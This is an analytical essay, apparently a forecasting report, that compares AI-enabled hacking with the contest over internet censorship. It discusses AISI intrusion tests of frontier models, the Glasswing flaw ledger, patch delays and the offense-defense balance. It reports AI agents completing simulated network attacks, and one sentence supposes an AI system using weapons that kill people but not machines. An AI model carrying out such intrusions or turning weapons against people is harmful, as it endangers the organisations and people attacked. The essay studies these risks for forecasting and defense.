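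The 32 steps are from The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a small and weakly defended network. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. That network had no active defenders either, so the progress from April to December is evidence that models got better at attacking, even if both tests exaggerate the chance of success against a guarded network. OpenAI considers both Astra models to have reached its "Critical" level for hacking. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can qualify by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. AISI said its results support that rating.

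The censorship record is most useful because it covers defenders who responded, which AISI left out. Tor's switch to new bridge ports would have looked like a complete success in a test lasting a month, because China took about five weeks to react. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that future tests include active defenders. RAND also saw one model continue a different model's attack, which saved time and money. An organisation that cleans up only part of a break-in could therefore leave the next attacker a cheaper way in.

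### More flaws found than fixed

AI has also increased the number of flaws people find in software. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), an analysis by the security company VulnCheck, counted 93,450 vulnerabilities published that year by November 9. Attackers use only some of them. Of the 442 that VulnCheck credited to Anthropic, it knew of only two that attackers had exploited.

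A low share isn't reassuring by itself, because the number of exploited flaws also depends on the total. Suppose attackers exploit 1% of the flaws published in a year:

93,450 × 1% ≈ 935 exploited flaws

If the total number of flaws doubled and the share exploited stayed the same, the number of exploited flaws would double too. The number of attacks might not double, because criminals may use one flaw against thousands of companies and another against a single target.

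Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source projects access to its strongest models to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of some of the results. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck analyzed the ledger, and Poireault (2026) reports his analysis in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

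| Entries in the ledger, November 2, 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 217 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported to them | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Total | 7,349 |

Excluding duplicates and withdrawals, about 4% of the 5,276 flaws were fixed. In the eight weeks before the November update, Anthropic's total findings grew by 11,813, while the number marked fixed grew by 15. Most of the total findings aren't in the ledger.

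The ledger undercounts fixes. Garrity, who is openly critical of the project, credits Anthropic with finding 442 published vulnerabilities, twice the number that the ledger marks as fixed. Cornelißen (2026) adds in *Glasswing* that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. Well-staffed projects can fix many vulnerabilities. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted by Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, said that the Linux kernel's developers repaired more than a thousand in October alone.

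But even with these allowances, checking and fixing flaws have not kept up with finding them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that the company's models had found more than 29,000 possible flaws and that its staff had been able to review only about 6,000. The company then began offering maintainers a scanner whose findings they check themselves, and sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had assessed or begun to assess, 19 (56%) weren't vulnerabilities, six were of low severity and nine were still undecided. Each false alarm took time that a volunteer could have spent fixing something.

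This resembles what happened to the circumventors who had a countermeasure to China's QUIC filter before the filter existed and still took fourteen months to build one into their tools. In both contests, a faster search saves little time when the delay is somewhere else. For a software flaw,

time exposed = time to find it + time to confirm it + time to write a fix + time to install it

AI has greatly shortened the first part. It can probably shorten the second and third too, since a model that finds a flaw can often propose a repair. The last part depends mostly on how each organisation runs its computers.

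The duplicates are a more hopeful sign for defenders. Garrity had warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else will find and fix it first, and the number of duplicates rose from 2 to about 1,670 in two months. Some may be flaws that Anthropic's models found twice. But if outsiders had also found many of them, different searchers' findings overlap a good deal. Overlap helps defenders in the zero-day model, which treats a flaw as harmless once the defender knows about it. That assumption doesn't fit the 4,866 reported flaws that nobody has marked fixed. If attackers find the same flaws while those reports are waiting, overlap helps them too.

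### Organisations that can't keep up

Organisations vary widely in how quickly they install fixes. Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone's *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Only 40% used two-factor login, and 19% had given any staff security training in the past year. Large technology companies may soon have agents that search all their software for flaws before release. Having such tools available changes very little for a company with an old system and nobody in charge of security.

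Many of these companies have been safe because attackers didn't bother with them. Murphy and Stone argue that skilled labour, and not a shortage of vulnerable targets, has limited the number of attacks. An attack is worthwhile for a criminal if

p × G > K

where p is the chance of success, G is the gain and K is the cost, including the risk of prison. Suppose an attack on a small firm has a 5% chance of earning $20,000. Its expected return is $1,000, so it isn't worth $5,000 of an expert's time, but it would be worth a few hundred dollars of computing. AISI's median of $168 suggests the scale, although that covers only the model's fees on a test network. A small firm's security can therefore become inadequate without getting any worse.

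Murphy and Stone also expect attackers to turn newly discovered flaws into working attacks faster. If the time this takes shrinks from a month to a day, a company that installs updates after two weeks goes from safe against most such attacks to exposed to nearly all of them. Matching today's best defenders would not be enough for weak organisations, because that standard is rising too.

Recent reports from the NCSC fit this argument fairly well. In late November 2026 the agency reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), none of the weaknesses were new, and the AI agents' tools gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get. The agents made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Attackers ran them on inexpensive open models or bought access to closed ones from illegal resellers.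 However, the NCSC gave no count, and in early November officials had seen no rise in exploitation to match the rise in discovered flaws. Both observations can be true if attackers mostly use AI to exploit old weaknesses in more places.

In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports a warning from Dave Chismon of the NCSC that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Withers makes a related point, that attackers can tolerate unreliable tools. The teams that broke their own services in the Hack The Box matches are a small example of why defenders have to be more careful.

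In censorship, the attacker was usually the poorly resourced side, and even governments without much expertise could buy a filtering system from Geedge. Small firms can also buy some protection. When Apple or Google improves its security, people who use its devices or servers benefit without doing anything. But many organisations also run their own software, which no outside supplier updates for them.

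### Where the censorship record agrees and where it misleads

The comparison holds best for false alarms. To avoid disrupting business, censors have let through some connections they wanted to block. AI agents lost matches by breaking the services they were protecting, and curl's maintainer had to deal with 19 reports of flaws that weren't vulnerabilities. A detector or bug-finder with a high success rate can still be hard to use if it raises too many false alarms.

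They also agree that who appears to be ahead can depend on how success is defined, as it does for China's firewall. In the Hack The Box study, the defenders' success rate fell from 54% to 15% as the definition became stricter, even though the machines and agents stayed the same.

The technical lessons carry over most directly to the end of an intrusion, when the attacker has to get stolen data out of a network unnoticed. The Russian hackers who borrowed meek already used a circumvention tool for a related purpose. A company's security team trying to spot stolen data leaving the network has the same problem as a censor, because the traffic it is looking for is rare and its detectors are imperfect. An attacker could also adapt a search like CircumVolve's to look for gaps in the company's filters. But the company has better options than a censor, because it can inspect its own computers and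 restrict a sensitive server to a handful of approved addresses.

The censorship record is most misleading about persistence. China's firewall keeps most people in largely because ordinary users give up when circumvention is a nuisance. An AI agent can keep working for 15 hours, or even 42, and its operator may not need to do anything else while it runs. Small obstacles could still make an attack more expensive, but there is little reason to expect them to deter hackers the way they deterred students in Beijing.

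The comparison may also mislead about speed. China took three years to filter QUIC by site name, while only eight months separated the first success on AISI's weakly defended network from a perfect record on its hardest one. A censor could wait because a few more people reading blocked pages did it no urgent harm, but a hospital with an unpatched server can't rely on its attackers being as slow.

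Finally, researchers can usually see whether a circumvention tool works, because its developers want people to know, whereas successful spies keep their break-ins secret. A lack of visible attacks after a rise in discovered flaws is therefore weaker evidence of failure than a lack of working proxies would be.

### Why biological attack is different

We can learn very little from the censorship record about biological attack, such as the deliberate release of a dangerous virus. A censor that misses a proxy one day can block it the next, and the people who used it in between have done no lasting damage to the filter. Hacking can do more lasting harm, since nobody can take back a stolen file, but a company can usually restore its computers and fix the vulnerability. A virus that spreads from person to person keeps copying itself after the attacker has stopped, so defenders may not get another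 chance to apply what they learned from the first attack.

This changes how good a defense has to be. If each serious attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If a defense has a 99% chance of stopping each attempt, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is about 63%. A censor with that success rate would be doing extremely well, but a government facing 100 attacks that could each cause a pandemic would more likely than not suffer one.

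Biological attacks also face obstacles that censorship circumvention and hacking don't. Murphy and Stone note that anyone can launch a cyberattack from a laptop, but making a new biological weapon requires access to a laboratory. Governments can regulate laboratories and materials in ways they can't regulate server rentals. Circumventors and hackers also improve by making thousands of quick attempts and seeing which ones work, and the need for physical experiments should slow that process. These obstacles may make biological attempts much rarer. Data on blocked websites can't be used to estimate how rare they would be or how much AI would change that, because both depend on biology and laboratory work.

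## What can a forecaster infer from one long contest?

Hacking resembles internet censorship closely enough that the history of one provides some evidence about the other. But a forecaster who treats every block and countermeasure of the past twenty years as a separate test will be far too confident.

### Why twenty years of moves are not twenty observations

*SoK* (Tschantz, Afroz and colleagues, 2016), a survey of how censors behave in practice, lists 34 censorship incidents that affected Tor between 2006 and 2014. China and Iran were responsible for 22 of them, and nine other countries for the remaining 12.

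Even those 12 weren't all separate. In 2012 Ethiopia, Kazakhstan, the Philippines and the United Arab Emirates all recognised Tor by the same encryption method in its servers' replies. The four governments may have had the same idea independently or bought it from the same supplier. Studies from around that time found Netsweeper's filters in Pakistan, Qatar, the Emirates and Yemen, and Blue Coat's in Burma, Qatar, Syria and the Emirates. A forecaster could therefore mistake one weakness in a vendor's product for four separate national failures.

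Some researchers also worked on several of these studies. Fifield worked on studies of active probing, blocking delays and domain fronting, and on the survey by Tschantz and colleagues. Houmansadr co-wrote *The Parrot is Dead* and later supervised CircumVolve. A mistaken assumption in one group's methods could affect several apparently independent findings.

Statisticians have a simple correction for observations that tend to agree with one another:

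effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of observations and ρ is the average correlation between any two of them. If ρ is 0.1, the 34 incidents are worth about 8 independent ones. If ρ is 0.3, they are worth about 3, and even a thousand incidents would be worth no more than 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3. Nobody has measured ρ for censorship, but it is surely well above zero. One case from a country with its own equipment and engineers would add more information than another incident between Tor and China, which Fifield considers an outlier among censors.

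### What never reaches the record

Tor dominates the list of incidents partly because its developers work in public. Tschantz and colleagues could search 747 of its blog posts and 13,337 of its bug reports, while the developers of most other tools had published much less. They also found only four papers that examined how real censors block circumvention tools.

A circumvention tool's early success is weak evidence that it can resist blocking. Fifield argues that even a fundamentally broken tool will get past most censors while few people use it. The real test comes when a tool becomes popular. In late 2013, Lantern grew from 200 Chinese users to 10,000 in two weeks, and China blocked it soon afterwards. Most well-documented failures therefore involve tools that were popular enough to attract censors' attention, and many of the tools that never failed may never have faced a serious attempt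 to block them.

Censors don't explain their methods, and some disguise their blocks. *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (2025) distinguishes overt censorship, such as a warning page, from covert censorship, which produces misleading errors. A user who blames such an error on a bad connection won't report a block. An attempt that fails to block anything is even harder to notice.

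Suppose censors try 100 blocks and half of them work. If outsiders learn of 45 of the successes but only 15 of the failures, they will see a success rate of 75%.

Academic publishing also distorts the record, because researchers get more credit for a new attack than for showing that nobody uses an old one. Fifield wrote in 2017 that, apart from active probing and perhaps tests of randomness, censors had not used most of the attacks in the academic literature. Researchers concentrated on recognising connections already in use, while censors mostly targeted the earlier stage, when users find a proxy and connect to it. Anyone judging the contest by the number of papers would have overestimated the danger to the tools. There is no reason to expect these distortions to cancel out.

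### Does the offense-defense balance rarely change?

Tabarrok argues from a much longer record that new technology rarely moves the balance for long. Deaths in war per head of world population varied greatly between 1400 and 2013 but showed almost no long-run trend, even though armies replaced horses and swords with tanks and aircraft. The cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s without giving either hackers or defenders a decisive lead. Tabarrok concludes that people who expect AI to upset the balance bear the burden of proof. The balance may be stable in part because attackers must also defend themselves, so a technology that makes attack easier threatens its owner too.

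O'Keefe (2024), in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, objects that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance. The balance concerns a particular pair of opponents and what they are fighting over, while the death rate combines all wars. A strong defense can also increase deaths by making wars longer, as in the First World War. O'Keefe suggests looking at territory instead. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30% of the world's land, and death rates don't show this concentration of power.

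The frequency of war may be no better a measure. Scholars have usually held that offensive advantages make war more likely, but Fearon's *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) argues that the history of military technology and organisation suggests "a surprising reversal of the conventional view". Forecasters can't infer who had the advantage from the number of wars if specialists disagree about whether an offensive advantage brings more wars or fewer.

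O'Keefe's other objections would matter even if the long-run average were stable. A temporary advantage may be enough to conquer or destroy an opponent, who gains nothing if the balance later recovers. An AI system might not need to defend itself against its own weapons, since poisoned air would kill people but not machines. The worst wars have also become deadlier. No war before 1600 killed more than 100 of every 100,000 people worldwide, but several have in each century since. One reader replied that this may only mean wars now involve more of the world at once. The English Civil War killed perhaps 4.5% of the country's population but hardly affected the global rate.

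A weaker version of Tabarrok's claim still holds. O'Keefe accepts that the lack of a long-run trend is an interesting form of stability, and it counts against forecasts that better technology will steadily raise the share of people who die in war. But it doesn't show that the balance between attack and defense stayed the same. *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) says that most analysts before 1914 failed to notice that machine guns and barbed wire had already shifted the balance far towards defense. If experts can miss a shift that large, a lack of reported shifts is weak evidence that none occurred.

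The same problems affect the censorship record. The number of people who get past the filters depends on how many want to, so it can stay flat even as the filters improve. A brief advantage can also be enough for a censor. A government that cuts communications during the week of an uprising may get what it wanted even if every circumvention tool works again a month later.

### How some old forecasts turned out

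The best-known forecast in the field is "The Net interprets censorship as damage and routes around it," by John Gilmore, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation. O'Toole (2021), in *Quote*, traces it to a book that Howard Rheingold published in September 1993. By 1994, according to Quote Investigator's *Quote Origin* (2021), Rheingold was calling internet censorship "technically impossible to carry out", a claim that Iran's 88-day shutdown alone refutes.

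Gilmore explained in a 2007 Giganews interview, *John Gilmore*, that his saying was about Usenet, an early discussion network in which computers passed articles to one another. If a computer had three sources and one of them censored an article, the other two still supplied it. An article has an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³) of arriving when three independent sources each drop it half the time, but only a 50% chance when all three depend on one national gateway that blocks half of all articles. So Gilmore was right about Usenet, but people applied his saying to countries where one censor controls every route.

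Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, set a deadline. In November 2013, as Selyukh (2013), in *Google's Schmidt predicts end of censorship within a decade*, reported, Schmidt expected better encryption to help people overcome surveillance. According to Irish Examiner's *Google boss says censorship will end in a decade*, Schmidt saw "a real chance" of getting rid of censorship within ten years, and even of making it impossible. The decade ended in November 2023, the same month that Hall and colleagues published their survey of the blocking techniques in use around the world. The event plainly didn't happen, but "a real chance" is hard to score. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error, is

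(p − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If Schmidt meant 10%, the penalty is only 0.01. If he meant 70%, it is 0.49.

Some forecasts were conditional. Fifield describes a 1996 article in which Rich Morin predicted that blocking by address would fail if a significant fraction of web servers also ran simple proxies. That never happened, so the forecast remains untested. Clayton and colleagues expected the advantage to "swing decisively to the firewall" if China bought equipment that tracked whole connections. Tschantz and colleagues date that upgrade to 2007, but Geneva was still finding ways past the firewall twelve years later, so "decisively" was too strong.

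Other forecasts failed because the world around the censor changed. Infranet's designers, who built an early circumvention tool, argued around 2001 that TLS would make a poor disguise because so few services used it that a censor could block them all. That was reasonable at the time, but circumvention tools converged on TLS once most of the web used it.

The prediction that imitation was hopeless is harder to judge. Houmansadr and colleagues called the approach "fundamentally flawed" and convincing mimicry of a system like Skype "an insurmountable challenge". Nobody has built a perfect copy of Skype, but tools that copied three bytes from TLS got past China's filter for more than a year. The forecast also changed what developers did. In a message to a Tor mailing list, *Research paper "The Parrot is Dead"*, Kadianakis (2013) responded to the study by considering transports that would run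 a real browser and a real web server. When developers abandon a method because of a warning, we can't observe how often it would have failed.

Researchers also expected states to avoid blocking major cloud companies. Robinson and colleagues surveyed 1,175 Chinese internet users and concluded that a censor wouldn't block a technology it considered "economically or politically indispensable". The most popular tool in their survey, GoAgent, relied on Google's cloud, and China blocked Google in 2014. In late 2017 Fifield described the strategy of choosing proxies so important that "the censor does not dare block them". In April 2018 Russia blocked more than 15 million addresses, many of them Amazon's and Google's.

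Russia did later retreat, so a forecast that it wouldn't keep tolerating the collateral damage would have been about right, but China never restored Google. "Indispensable" is also a risky word in a forecast, because after any block someone can say the service must have been dispensable. Fifield recommended the wording "in order to block X, the censor would have to do Y", which is better because it allows for a censor willing to do Y.

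Dixon and colleagues did better in 2016, when they called it "conceivable" that companies would change their systems in a way that prevented domain fronting. Google did so within two years, but a prediction that weak would not have been wrong even if no company had.

These forecasts can't provide a reliable success rate for the field, because people remember the bold ones and nobody collects dull forecasts that turned out to be right.

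### A modest update

Bayes' rule gives a way to turn such evidence into a forecast:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability if its rival is true)

A forecaster might be unsure whether slow installation of fixes or slow discovery of flaws will limit defenders more. In the QUIC case, a countermeasure existed for years before most tools used it. If a pattern like this has a 60% chance of appearing when installation is the main limit and a 30% chance when discovery is, the forecaster, starting from even odds, should move to 2 to 1, or 67%, in favor of installation.

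That assumes the pattern is relevant to hacking. If it isn't, the two hypotheses should predict it equally well, say with a 45% chance each. With probability r that it is relevant, the ratio becomes

(r × 0.60 + (1 − r) × 0.45) ÷ (r × 0.30 + (1 − r) × 0.45)

| Chance that the pattern is relevant | New odds, starting from even | Probability of the first hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 to 1 | 67% |
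| 50% | 1.4 to 1 | 58% |
| 25% | 1.2 to 1 | 54% |

The largest mistake would be to double the odds for every round of the contest. Twenty doublings turn even odds into about a million to one. If the rounds amount to only three independent observations, the odds are 8 to 1. If there is also an even chance that none of them is relevant, the odds fall to about 2.6 to 1.

Selective publication weakens the evidence further. Suppose 20 research groups independently try to get past a filter, and each has a 20% chance of success if filters are weak but 10% if they are strong. The chance that at least one group succeeds is 98.8% with weak filters and 87.8% with strong ones. A single published success should multiply the odds that filters are weak by only about 1.1, even though each group is twice as likely to succeed against weak filters. The number of groups that tried and failed would be much more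 informative, but failures seldom get published.

### Choosing a different contest

A forecaster could also have started with spam. Techdirt's *Can The Internet Survive Censorship?* (2002), which discusses an article by the internet scholar Jonathan Zittrain, groups spam blocking with state censorship because both put filters inside a network designed to carry data without inspecting it. Users of large email services now see little of the spam sent to them. Recipients also willingly help the defender by marking messages that the filter missed.

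Spam filtering suggests the opposite about fixes, because an email company can protect millions of mailboxes at once by updating one filter, without waiting for anyone to install anything. If that pattern is twice as likely under the rival hypothesis, it cancels the update from the QUIC case and returns the odds to even. Each comparison fits some organizations. A company whose supplier updates all its software remotely is more like the email user, while a hospital with an old server that nobody maintains is more like someone waiting for a new version of a circumvention tool.

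Averaging several contests isn't a complete answer either, because an average can hide a conflict that has become more dangerous. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance*, an essay on AI and biotechnology, imagines an invasion in which attackers must spend three times as much as defenders to take half of a country's territory, but only as much as defenders to take all of it. The essay also describes a border wall that stops one neighbour's army but makes a biological attack more tempting to another neighbour, because the disease is less likely to spread back.

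Past cases are more useful when they match the kind of change as well as the kind of contest. Garfinkel and Dafoe distinguish between an increase in an existing capability and a new form of force, and expect the effects of an increase to be easier to predict. Past cases in which an existing capability grew may therefore be a reasonable guide to tools that find more software flaws of a familiar type. They are a poorer guide to an entirely new method of attack, because both sides have to discover suitable tactics by trial and error.

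A forecaster can use the feature-by-feature comparison with hacking to decide how much weight to give each contest, preferably before looking up who won it. Among censorship contests, China's may not be the best choice for this comparison. Fifield points out that university and corporate networks often differ from national ones in how much wrongful blocking they tolerate and how much computation they can devote to each connection. A company's filters are probably a closer match for its defenses against hackers than the Great Firewall is, but far fewer researchers have studied corporate filters.
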